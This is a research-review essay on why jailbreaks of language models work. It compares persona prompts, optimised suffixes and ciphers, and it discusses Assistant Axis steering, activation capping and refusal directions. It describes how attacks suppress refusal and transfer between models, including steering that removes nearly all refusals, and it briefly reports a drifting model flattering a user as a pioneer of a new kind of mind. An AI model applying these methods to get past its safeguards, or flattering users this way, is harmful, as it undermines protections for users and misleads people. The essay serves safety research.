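*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, a 2025 attack paper, reports that persona prompts developed on one model also reduced refusals on others, although fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harmful answers.

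### The comparison the prediction needs

Personas and ciphers differ in at least three ways, any of which might affect transfer.

| Kind of attack | Ordinary prose | Gives the model a character | Model must decode the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | Yes | Yes | No |
| Persuasive rewording | Yes | No | No |
| Plain instruction not to refuse | Yes | No | No |
| Optimised suffix | Request only | No | No |
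| Cipher | No | No | Yes |

The most useful comparison is between the first row and the next two. Persuasive rewordings and plain instructions not to refuse are as readable as an assigned persona, but they don't replace the Assistant character. If personas transferred more widely than both at equal strength, character would be a plausible reason. If all three transferred equally well, readability would be enough to explain their advantage over ciphers, without any role for character.

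Comparing personas with optimised suffixes is closer to the original prediction, because suffixes are the standard gate attack. But unlike personas, suffixes are gibberish, so the persuasive rewordings serve as a control for readability.

Angell and colleagues already have most of the material. Their 33 types include persuasive rewordings, instructions that suppress refusal, and two sets of suffixes, all applied to the same requests and scored by the same judge. One could sort the results into the rows above and match the prompts by strength. The persona prompts would need care to sort, because the amoral chatbot prompt also tells the model not to refuse and so belongs partly in the third row.

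### Why suffixes transfer unevenly

Optimised suffixes sometimes transfer, although those of Zou and colleagues worked far better on GPT-4 than on Claude 2. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes failed transfers to overfitting, meaning that the optimised text depends too closely on the source model's parameters.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for measurable reasons why some suffixes transfer and others don't. They studied four chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each of the two smaller models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They counted a suffix as transferring if it worked on a different request or a different model.

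Three properties correlated strongly with transfer. The first belongs to the request. Requests that activated the refusal direction less, even without a suffix, were easier to jailbreak. The other two describe what the suffix does to the model's activations. If *a* is the activation vector for the request alone, *a*′ the vector after adding the suffix, and *r* the refusal direction, then

$$\text{push} = a \cdot r - a' \cdot r$$

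The push measures how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal. The remaining property, the orthogonal shift, is the size of the rest of the movement. In a made-up two-dimensional case where the first coordinate measures refusal, a suffix that moved a request from (8, 0) to (3, 4) would have a push of 5 and an orthogonal shift of 4. Suffixes with a larger push and a larger orthogonal shift transferred more often. Similarity of meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

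The importance of the push supports classifying suffixes as gate attacks, since the ones that transfer suppress the signal associated with refusal. The orthogonal shift complicates that classification. It measures only the distance moved, so the movement could reflect a different reading of the request, a change in the speaker, or something unrelated to either.

Ball and colleagues also compared transfer in both directions between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, and found that suffixes optimised on Llama worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. Angell and colleagues could not have seen such a difference in their main comparison because they averaged the two directions for each pair. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain transfer. A suffix strong enough for a well-defended model may be more than strong enough for a weaker one. But Qwen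 was easier to jailbreak in general, so more suffixes might have worked on it whatever their source.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found even larger variation. They used text alone to attack 16 systems that combine a language model with an image encoder. They optimised each suffix on two of the systems and tested it on the other 14. The same suffix could succeed every time on one system and never on another. Transfer seemed stronger between systems built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. Systems with the same language model share both its pre-training and any safety training it received, so we can't tell from this pattern which of the two matters.

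Suffixes may also be becoming less useful as a comparison group. Angell said that they mostly fail on current models. Transfer can only be tested with attacks that work on the source model, so researchers using newer models may have too few working suffixes to compare with persona prompts.

### Text and internal representations

An attacker who can run a model on his own computer can also alter its activations directly instead of the text. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on the input can transfer between models, but attacks on internal representations do not unless the two models arrange their representations in the same way.

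They start with two idealised networks that always give the same output for the same input. The first turns an input *x* into an internal vector φ(*x*) and reads its output as *w* · φ(*x*). The second rotates all its internal vectors and rotates *w* to match, so the two rotations cancel out. Any change to the input must then affect both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a vector *δ* directly to the internal representation, the outputs change by different amounts:

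$$\text{first network: } w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second network: } w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

Here *Q* is the rotation that relates the two networks. If *Q* is random, the best attack on the first network is as likely to push the second in the wrong direction as in the right one. The size of its effect on the second network is typically about √(2/(π*H*)) times that on the first, where *H* is the number of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the effect would typically be about 1.2% as large.

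The researchers found the same pattern in eight real language models. They used soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors that enter the model in place of words. They grouped models that take vectors of the same length, attacked each model five times, and tested the resulting soft prompts on the rest of its group. The soft prompts were overwhelmingly ineffective on the other models, and most caused no increase in harmful answers. The exceptions occurred between models with closely aligned representations.

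This explains much about transfer, but it doesn't favour either character or refusals as the level at which jailbreaks work. Persona prompts and gibberish suffixes can both transfer because they are text. Persona vectors and refusal directions are internal to a model, so by this reasoning neither should work in an unrelated model without some way of translating between the two models' representations.

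A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds that text enters models through a shared, discrete tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Systems built on the same language model do share a tokenizer, but different model families use different ones. The effect of a gibberish suffix may depend on the particular tokens for which the attacker optimised it, whereas an ordinary sentence keeps its meaning however a model splits it. Persona prompts could therefore transfer between families better than suffixes because they are written in ordinary language, not because they work through a model's character. Persuasive rewordings should then transfer better than suffixes too.

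### Whether gates differ as much as the prediction assumes

The transfer prediction also assumes that each developer's refusal training produces a distinct refusal mechanism. There is fairly good evidence against a strong version of this assumption. Arditi and colleagues' method for finding a refusal direction worked on every model they tried, Ball and colleagues used it to analyse suffixes on four models, and researchers have since transferred a refusal direction from one architecture to another.

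Even if a single direction controls refusal in each of two models, the list of numbers that specifies it can differ between them. Gupta and colleagues' idealised networks show why copying the raw vector from one model to the other would then fail. The models would still share the organisation of refusal, and perhaps its position relative to other concepts.

That may be enough to weaken the transfer prediction. An attack written in ordinary language does not depend on where a model stores its refusal direction. If a plain instruction not to apologise suppresses refusal in one model, it could do so in another, because both can follow the instruction and both have learned the same kind of refusal. Such a gate attack might transfer as widely as any persona. Suffixes would then transfer unevenly because they are gibberish, which has to reach the gate by a route that differs from model to model,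 and their uneven record would be little evidence of whether the gates themselves are alike.

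## Pulling the model back to its Assistant persona

If a persona prompt works by moving a model away from its Assistant persona, then moving the model back should undo the attack, even with no direct change to its refusals. Steering lets researchers test this within a single model, which avoids the differences between developers that confound transfer studies. Lu and colleagues ran the test on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, steering each model along the Assistant Axis.

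### Finding the axis

They began with 275 roles, from consultants and editors to ghosts and swarms. In every role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, for 1,200 answers per role. The questions left room for character. One asked what the speaker thought of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model picked out the answers that were fully in role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model's default voice, using neutral system prompts or none. The axis is the difference between the two:

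$$v = \text{mean}(\text{default answers}) - \text{mean}(\text{role vectors})$$

An answer's position on the axis is its projection onto *v*, and a higher value means the answer is closer to the Assistant. The second term averages over heroes, villains and everyone in between, so the axis is built to measure how far a model is from the Assistant rather than how wicked it has become.

When Lu and colleagues looked for the main direction of variation among the roles alone, they found one similar to the axis, with the default Assistant almost at its end. This suggests that the axis isn't just an artefact of the subtraction. Gemma's base model also represented individual roles almost exactly as the chat model did when both processed the same text, which fits the idea that models learn their characters in pre-training.

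Steering the model along the axis changes which character it plays. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

### Steering against persona jailbreaks

The jailbreak test used 1,100 pairs of persona prompt and question from the dataset of the 2023 persona-modulation study. Some of the questions sound innocent out of context, such as one about reducing overhead costs, which the model had to answer as a tax evader. Others in the dataset are openly criminal, including one about ransomware, so this is a better test of safeguards than the mild questions published in 2023. The three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases with the personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the questions alone. The judge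 model agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers.

Steering models towards the Assistant persona cut harmful answers substantially, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama was asked, while playing an eco-extremist, how to disrupt polluting businesses. It suggested vandalism before steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators afterwards.

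This is the most direct support so far for the repair prediction. Experiments that vary the prompt change both the persona and the words the model reads. Here the researchers kept the prompt the same and changed only the model's activations, along a direction they had found without using jailbreaks or refusals of harmful requests. If steering had worked by strengthening the refusal gate, refusals should have replaced most of the harmful answers.

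The small rise in refusals is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the questions contain nothing the Assistant would refuse. Steered Qwen answered the tax evader's question about overheads with ordinary advice to negotiate better supplier contracts and outsource. Steered models did sometimes refuse plainly improper questions. Steered Llama, playing a crooked private investigator, declined to explain how to get into other people's accounts and offered advice on protecting one's own. Both answers fit a restored Assistant, but they are selected examples. Checking the pattern across the dataset would require each model's refusal rate on the same questions without a persona or steering, which the paper does not report separately.

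Some of the steered answers don't sound like the ordinary Assistant either. When Qwen was playing a trafficker and was asked how it chose its victims, it gave bland advice about interviewing job candidates. An unsteered Qwen with no persona would probably have understood the question. Constant steering towards one end of the axis may overshoot, making the model obliging but unable to see what it is being asked. If so, some of the drop in harm came from the model misunderstanding questions rather than objecting to them.

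Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) partially replicated this work in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, using only openly unsafe requests. They rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B from 30 roles and 50 questions and got nearly the same direction. They then combined a well-known prompt that assigns a harmful character with 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages. The model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of requests when unsteered and 22.9% when steered towards the Assistant. Steering it away from the Assistant raised the rate only to 57.7%, perhaps because the prompt had already produced most of the effect. Lu and colleagues also found only a slight increase when steering away. If the prompt also forbade refusal, as such prompts often do, steering towards the Assistant was effective even against an attack that targeted both the model's character and its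 refusals.

### Activation capping

Steering pushes on every answer, including those that were fine already. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a floor under the model's position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* is the activation vector, *v* is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position on the axis, and *τ* is the floor. Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the first is the axis, so *v* = (1, 0), and suppose *τ* = 5. An activation of (2, 7) has a position of 2, which is 3 below the floor, so the minimum is −3. Subtracting −3 times *v* moves the activation to (5, 7). An activation of (6, 7) is already above the floor, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. In both cases the second coordinate, which stands for everything else the model represents, stays the same.

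The researchers applied the cap at every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and report capping results only for these two models. With the best settings, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives the reduction as roughly 50%. It may be safer to expect the lower figure on new attacks, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and appear to have chosen the best one using the same kinds of jailbreaks and tests they then reported.

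The fourth test is sensible to include because a floor on Assistant-like behaviour might make a model stiff with people in distress. There is no sign of this in the scores.

The cap is less selective than the formula suggests. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of answers, which they say is about where the Assistant's average answer lies. Many ordinary Assistant answers must therefore fall a little below the floor and get a small push. The effect may be larger in other languages. Yoo and colleagues extracted an axis in each of 31 languages and found that the cosine similarity with the English axis, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. They also found that the model's normal state lay above the English-calibrated floor in English but below it in all 30 other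 languages. A developer who installed the English cap would therefore also alter the model's everyday answers in Swahili.

The model's normal state also lay further from the Assistant in languages with less training data. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller push might move the model fully into a role in those languages, which would help explain why jailbreaks succeed more often there. But in one of their own measurements, Qwen fully took on its assigned role in only 37.9% of answers in low-resource languages, compared with 82.4% in high-resource ones. Qwen seems to have been worse at playing any character in low-resource languages, including the Assistant.

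### The harm that remains

If the 60% reduction started from success rates between 65.3% and 88.5%, then between 26% and 35% of the persona prompts would still have succeeded, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. This remainder could be the share of harm that has nothing to do with the model's character, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the floor was a compromise. Lu and colleagues chose it to preserve performance on the four tests, and a higher floor might have removed more harm but hurt performance more.

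The axis is also only one dimension of character. Between four and 19 dimensions were needed to account for 70% of the variation among the roles, depending on the model. Capping changes only the model's position on this axis, so a model could satisfy the floor while keeping much of what makes it sound like a trafficker. A calm, methodical trafficker who explains things clearly may be quite close to the Assistant on this axis.

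Even after capping, the Assistant may be willing to play the part, because the persona prompt is still in the context and the Assistant follows instructions. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading. With the cap on, Qwen still accepted the role but steered each request towards something legal or refused it. In other cases, the restored Assistant may have played the part faithfully and given harmful answers.

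The information broker example also counts against the suspicion that capping works merely by making the model ignore its system prompt or instructions, because Qwen had clearly registered the role and its answers still changed.

### The comparison nobody has run

The second half of the repair prediction is that restoring the persona should do less against gate attacks. Lu and colleagues tested only persona prompts, and Yoo and colleagues tested only one. No published replication seems to have tested the same intervention against an optimised suffix or a dictated opening. So it remains possible that moving a model towards the Assistant protects it against every kind of jailbreak, especially since the Assistant Axis may overlap with the refusal direction.

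Chowdhury and colleagues come closest, with a different intervention on four models. They shifted the activations where the answer begins towards the average they take when one part of the role-play prompt is absent. In prompts without a persona, countering the scenario's effect this way lowered harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 percentage points, and countering the effect of the closing instructions lowered it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. With a persona, the results were inconsistent. Countering the scenario still lowered Gemma's rate by 68.1 points, but several effects on the Qwen models were close to zero, and countering the instructions raised Llama's rate by 1.6 points.

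An internal edit can therefore remove much of the harm without targeting the persona, so a drop in harmful answers under steering does not by itself show that the attack worked by changing the persona. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, part of the evidence for that must come from the content of the steered answers.

Capping would make the missing test unusually easy to interpret, because it acts only when the model falls below the floor. If a gibberish suffix suppresses refusal but leaves the Assistant persona in place, the model's position on the axis should stay roughly normal while it gives the harmful answer, and the cap should hardly change anything. The two-level account would be in doubt if the cap blocked suffixes as well as it blocks personas. Researchers could learn much of this without capping, by recording where models sit on the axis while a suffix is working.

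### Angels and demons

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's distance from the Assistant predicts whether it will answer harmfully in the next turn. In the first turn, they gave each model one of the 275 roles and a question unrelated to the role or to the later harmful request. In the second turn, they asked one of 440 harmful questions from the jailbreak dataset. This gave them a position on the axis and a rate of harmful answers for each of the 2,750 combinations of role and first question.

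The further a model was from the Assistant persona after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models still close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. But distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers, based on the squares of those correlations.

Much of the rest seems to depend on who the character is. Lu and colleagues point out that the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. This is close to the signature prediction for a saint and a swindler. They conclude that leaving the Assistant makes harmful traits possible but doesn't guarantee them. Using the axis as an alarm therefore has a drawback, because a monitor that flagged every distant character would stop the angel and a novelist's ghosts and bards as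 well as the demon.

Distinguishing an angel persona from a demon persona requires a direction for the trait itself. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests with such a direction in a model fine-tuned to have an evil character. Successful jailbreaks that matched the character produced strong activity along the "evil" direction, while failed direct malicious requests left it near its baseline. However, the two groups differed both in the kind of attack and in whether it succeeded. An answer with harmful content might activate the direction however the attacker obtained it, so a successful gate attack would have been a better control.

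### Whether a character holds itself in place

The first turn of the two-turn test established the role without any harmful content, which avoids one obstacle to testing the persistence prediction. But the instruction to play the role was still in the context when the model received the harmful question. The demon may have persisted because the model had settled into the role, or the model may have followed the instruction again.

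Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt and no jailbreak. The tested models mostly stayed near the Assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but gradually drifted away from it in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI. In one case, Qwen at first hedged about its own awareness, but later told a user whose relatives were worried that the user was a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

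The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the latest user message than on a character building up over the conversation. The researchers turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used each summary to predict the position of the next answer. These predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77). When the researchers used the same summaries to predict how far the model had moved since its previous answer, the predictions accounted for only 10% of the variation in movement.

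In a hypothetical example, two models start at 10 on the axis, and each receives three emotional messages followed by a practical one. The latest message alone sets the position of the model without memory, while each message moves the model with memory two points from wherever it was.

| Message | No memory: position | No memory: change | Memory: position | Memory: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
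| Emotional | 4 | −6 | 8 | −2 |
| Emotional | 4 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Emotional | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Practical | 10 | +6 | 6 | +2 |

In the model without memory, an emotional message always puts the position at 4, whether that is a change of −6 or 0. In the model with memory, it always changes the position by −2, which can leave it at 8, 6 or 4. Lu and colleagues' figures look much more like those of the model without memory. They count against a strong version of the persistence prediction, in which a character builds up turn by turn and persists until something dislodges it.

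The figures don't rule out a weaker version, in which the model takes two or three turns to settle. Someone who writes about grief in one message will probably write about it in the next, so you can tell a good deal about the earlier messages from the latest one. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated users read the model's replies, and a user whose chatbot has started talking like a mystic will write back differently. The message may then predict the model's position partly because it reflects where the model already was.

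Keeping the last message fixed and varying what came before it avoids this problem. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for coding assistants in *ContextEcho*, though not for jailbreaks. They took snapshots of real coding sessions, asked the model an unrelated question at each point, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model might say after filler that it has no preferences, but name Python and explain why after hours of debugging. In 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered a score for Assistant-like manner by at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 3.

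History therefore matters even when the last message is the same. But the shift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards, much as a few reckless examples were enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the models were probably not developing a character from the particular events of a session. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. Ding and colleagues report that results from placebo exchanges suggest that the reset was generic, so the reminder's content may not have mattered much. They measured manner and do not assume that an underlying persona changed.

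The information broker conversation shows how this can happen after a jailbreak. Without the cap, Qwen moved far from the Assistant and gave unethical advice. A question about its background, which required it to invent a biography, moved it further away. Questions that required ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After several of these, it was in the Assistant's normal range again. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of its replies. The original instruction to be a broker was in the context the whole time. In this one conversation, the character depended on questions that suited it, though the model did not drop it immediately.

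Studies of assigned personas in general also find that the personas fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models depart from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation and eventually return to their default way of responding. One proposed reason is that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a related view, that a model talking without a human partner converges on whatever manner its training reinforced most. If so, a model should usually return to the Assistant persona as a conversation continues, except in conversations like the emotional and philosophical ones, where the user keeps drawing it away.

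None of these results shows what happens when the instruction to play a character is removed and only the character's own words remain. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an accidental case of this in a persistent AI agent. The persona lost its system-level position but remained in the conversation, and the paper describes the outcome as a reversion of identity. A comparable jailbreak experiment would assign the demon, let it answer a few harmless questions in character, delete the instruction, and then make the harmful request. The control would make the same request after the Assistant had answered those questions as itself. Any extra harm in the demon condition would have to come from the character the model had read in its own replies.

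## Does refusal depend on who the model takes itself to be?

When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the Assistant, harmful answers fell sharply but refusals hardly rose. This leaves open how changing the character affects refusal. In the toy model, the gate still blocks most openly harmful requests when the model plays a villain, unless playing the villain also weakens the gate. Researchers can test whether it does by changing a model's persona and its refusal signal separately and measuring how each affects the other.

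### A compliant direction and a refusal direction

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted two directions from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted a refusal direction in the usual way, from harmful and harmless instructions, and what they call a compliant persona direction by comparing activations under system prompts that favoured full, direct answers with those under prompts that favoured evasion. Pushing the models along the compliant direction cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

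The compliant and refusal directions are nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen (−1 would mean exact opposites). Zhong and Li conclude that the push cannot work by cancelling the refusal signal. The cosines alone don't establish this, because a long push in a nearly unrelated direction can still cancel a short signal. If the refusal signal in Llama had a length of 5 and the push a length of 30, the push would move the activations 30 × 0.18 = 5.4 units against refusal, enough to cancel the signal. A cleaner test would use only the part of the compliant direction at right angles to refusal.

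Zhong and Li's version of the Assistant Axis barely overlaps with the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. Moving these models towards the Assistant should therefore add almost nothing directly to the refusal signal, which fits the small rise in refusals that Lu and colleagues saw in other models.

Zhong and Li sorted the answers into three groups. A refusal contains a stock refusal phrase near its start. A bypass contains no such phrase, and at least one of two judge models rates it as harmful. They call all other answers degenerate and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic, but this group probably includes many ordinary harmless replies, since 25.9% of Qwen's answers fall into it without steering.

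| Intervention | Llama: refused / bypass / degenerate | Qwen: refused / bypass / degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 / 1.0 / 1.6% | 69.0 / 5.1 / 25.9% |
| Compliant push | 1.6 / 42.2 / 56.2% | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.0% |
| Push, refusal added earlier | 2.6 / 95.8 / 1.6% | 23.0 / 66.1 / 10.9% |
| Push, refusal added later | 42.8 / 30.7 / 26.5% | 69.6 / 16.9 / 13.4% |
| Push, refusal added later at two layers | 65.5 / 24.6 / 9.9% | 70.0 / 18.5 / 11.5% |
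| Push, compliant direction removed at the same layer | 96.8 / 1.6 / 1.6% | 67.1 / 6.4 / 26.5% |
| Push, removed two layers later | 85.9 / 10.2 / 3.8% | 75.7 / 12.8 / 11.5% |
| Push, removed four layers later | 49.8 / 18.8 / 31.3% | 38.3 / 27.8 / 33.9% |
| Push, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6 / 44.4 / 54.0% | 32.3 / 30.4 / 37.4% |

The push toward compliance eliminated nearly all of Llama's refusals, but fewer than half of the answers that replaced them were harmful. Both models still answered 50 harmless questions coherently under the push, so it had not simply broken them.

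Adding the refusal direction before the push did not restore refusals, but adding it afterward raised Llama's refusal rate to 42.8%, or to 65.5% with a second addition slightly later. Zhong and Li infer that the model still determines that it should refuse, and that the persona keeps this from affecting the answer. In a check that supports this inference, neither model refused any of the 50 harmless questions when given both the push and the late refusal direction. The added direction apparently produced refusals only when the model had also detected some harm in the request.

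The 95.8% bypass rate after the early addition depends almost entirely on one judge, Llama Guard 3. The StrongREJECT judge gave the same answers from Llama an average score of 0.008 out of 1, and a third judge found almost no usable harmful information in them.

In Zhong and Li's headline result, Llama's refusals returned to 96.8% when they removed the compliant direction at the same layer where they had just added it. This nearly undoes the intervention, so a return to normal is expected. Removing the direction two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, which is more informative because most of the effect was still reversible after further processing. Removing a random direction at that later layer had no effect.

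They also tried removing the direction two layers before the push, which restored nothing. They count this as evidence that the effect belongs to a narrow band of layers, but a removal that comes before the push could never have undone it. The drop to 49.8% four layers after the push is better evidence about timing, and suggests that the push gradually affects parts of the computation that removing one direction can't repair.

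These results are consistent with the model computing a refusal signal that the persona then blocks. They are also consistent with simple cancellation, because removing the compliant direction also removes whatever part of the push opposed refusal.

### Is "compliant" a character?

Some of the system prompts used to derive the compliant direction describe a speaker, such as a knowledgeable professional among colleagues, but most describe only how to behave. The contrasting prompts instruct the model to deflect, lecture or refuse. The direction therefore mostly captures the difference between being instructed to answer and being instructed not to, so steering the model along it resembles a gate attack more than a character attack.

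The push has a cosine with the Assistant Axis of +0.10 in Llama and +0.13 in Qwen, so it moves the models slightly towards the Assistant, if it moves them along that axis at all. This also suggests that a model can stop refusing without clearly taking on a different character.

The direction for answering rather than refusing (the compliant direction) has little to do with the refusal direction. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it may largely reflect how harmful the request is. The compliant direction comes from comparing instructions about how to behave. If models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse, the two directions should differ.

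Zhong and Li also extracted directions for being evil, callous, hostile and arrogant, and for being nurturing, supportive, patient and diplomatic. These traits are better candidates for a character than compliance is, and steering with them changed how hostile or attentive the models' answers were. But Zhong and Li tested only the compliant direction on harmful requests. A drop in refusals under the evil or arrogant direction would have been much stronger support for the claim in their title.

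### Strengthening refusal against a role-play prompt

An actual role-play prompt changes many things at once, and its text stays in the context while the model writes. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested defences against such prompts, mainly in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that carries earlier text forward in a compressed running state. A transformer such as Llama instead uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly.

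When a classifier flagged a request as harmful, they strengthened the refusal direction in the activations and suppressed what they call the persona direction, the change the role-play wrapper makes to the activations for a harmful request. They tested both changes on a role-play prompt in Falcon-Mamba and on a prompt with a ruthless, scheming character in Mistral-7B, a transformer.

| Change to the activations | Falcon-Mamba: attack success | Mistral: attack success |
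|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona direction | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona direction by itself had almost no effect on attack success. With refusal strengthened, it lowered attack success by a further 20.5 percentage points in Falcon-Mamba and 72 in Mistral. If persona and refusal worked independently, the effect of suppressing the persona should not depend so heavily on the strength of refusal. In these models, something in the role-play wrapper seems to weaken even an artificially strengthened refusal signal.

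Suppressing the persona was not enough to restore refusal in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment, which suggests that the persona was not the only thing holding refusal back. Removing the compliant direction was enough for Zhong and Li, probably because they had given the models plain harmful requests and added that direction themselves. Once they removed it, the models' ordinary refusal signal was available. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment, the role-play text was still in the context and could affect the model in ways that suppressing one direction doesn't block.

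The name "persona direction" is also too narrow, because comparing wrapped with unwrapped requests captures everything the wrapper adds, including any instruction about refusing and any unusual format as well as the character.

The partly defended answers show more directly how a model can return to a character after a refusal. When one version of the defence strengthened refusal at several layers, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13. The judge still rated 30.0% of the answers as harmful, and some of these gave the forbidden explanation after the disclaimer. Bosco and Srinivasan think this happens because the model keeps picking the character up again from the context as it writes. Their phrase search found 28 clear cases, so unless it missed many, this pattern accounts for fewer than half of the roughly 60 harmful answers.

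Those 28 cases still matter for the idea that the gate operates in the first few words, because a role-play prompt can apparently overcome a model's tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun.

The relation between the persona direction and the refusal direction depends on the model's architecture and on where in the model it is measured. In the state-space and recurrent models, the two point partly in opposite directions, with cosines of −0.30 in two Mamba models and −0.49 in RWKV-6. In the residual stream of two transformers, the running total to which each layer adds its output, the cosines are strongly positive, at +0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.74 in Mistral-7B. In the output of the attention component, before it is added to the residual stream, the cosines in both transformers lie between −0.11 and +0.17.

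Zhong and Li also measured Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, but got a cosine with the opposite sign, −0.18. The two studies extracted different things and called both "persona", so there is no single value for how persona relates to refusal, even in one model. A positive cosine for a jailbreak wrapper isn't surprising, since the wrapper may itself read like a harmful request. The cosine also doesn't predict whether an attack works. The scheming character's direction had a positive cosine with refusal in both Mistral (+0.76) and Llama (+0.55), but the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on Mistral and 1.0% on Llama.

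It does affect whether the two defences can work together. If *c* is the cosine between the persona and refusal directions, and the defender adds a push towards refusal and then removes the persona direction completely, the remaining share of the push towards refusal is

$$\text{share remaining} = 1 - c^2$$

Only 42% of the push remains in Mistral's residual stream, where *c* is 0.76, compared with nearly all of it at the attention output, where *c* is −0.02. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied the combined defence to the residual stream, it left attack success at 100.0%, compared with 5.0% at the attention output. Losing 58% of the push would certainly have weakened the defence in the residual stream, though it may not fully explain why every attack succeeded.

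### Who the model takes the user to be

A model may also refuse some kinds of user more readily than others. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this user persona, the model's estimate of what the user is like. They tested Llama 2 13B on 100 requests, most of them harmful but worded to sound less so. Without any intervention, the model answered 39%.

They then described the user in about 100 first-person statements placed before the request, or steered the model with an activation direction for the user's character. To find each direction, they turned the statements into yes-or-no questions and compared the model's activations for the two answers. They applied the same method to statements about refusing.

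| Trait (% of requests answered, baseline 39%) | Stated in the prompt | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish user | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Unlawful user | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Altruistic user | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Curious user | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| User who prefers coffee to tea | 42 | 45 | 40 |
| Refusal | 25 | 32 | 42 |

Subtracting the direction for a selfish user raised the rate to 53% (52% in the paper's summary), while subtracting the refusal direction raised it only to 42%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that changing the user persona is more effective than controlling refusal directly.

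The coffee drinker is a problem for that comparison. The researchers included this user as a control, since liking coffee should not affect whether a request is safe to answer. With the coffee direction added, the model answered 45% of requests, slightly more than it did with refusal subtracted. With 100 requests, chance can easily shift a rate by five points, so the refusal result is hard to distinguish from no effect. The result for the selfish user is further from the baseline, but only eight points above the control.

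The selfish-user direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal direction, so subtracting one subtracts most of the other. Some of this similarity may come from the yes-or-no format, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that directions built to predict "yes" resembled one another whatever their subject. Even so, the two directions are too similar to support a sharp contrast between controlling the persona and controlling refusal.

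A better refusal direction would probably have reversed the ranking. Arditi and colleagues derived theirs from actual requests rather than questions about refusing. When they removed it from the smaller Llama-2 7B, run without a system prompt, the model gave harmful answers in 79.9% of cases. The figures aren't directly comparable because the requests and judges differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the 42% reflects a weak method of finding refusal directions rather than a limit on what such directions can do.

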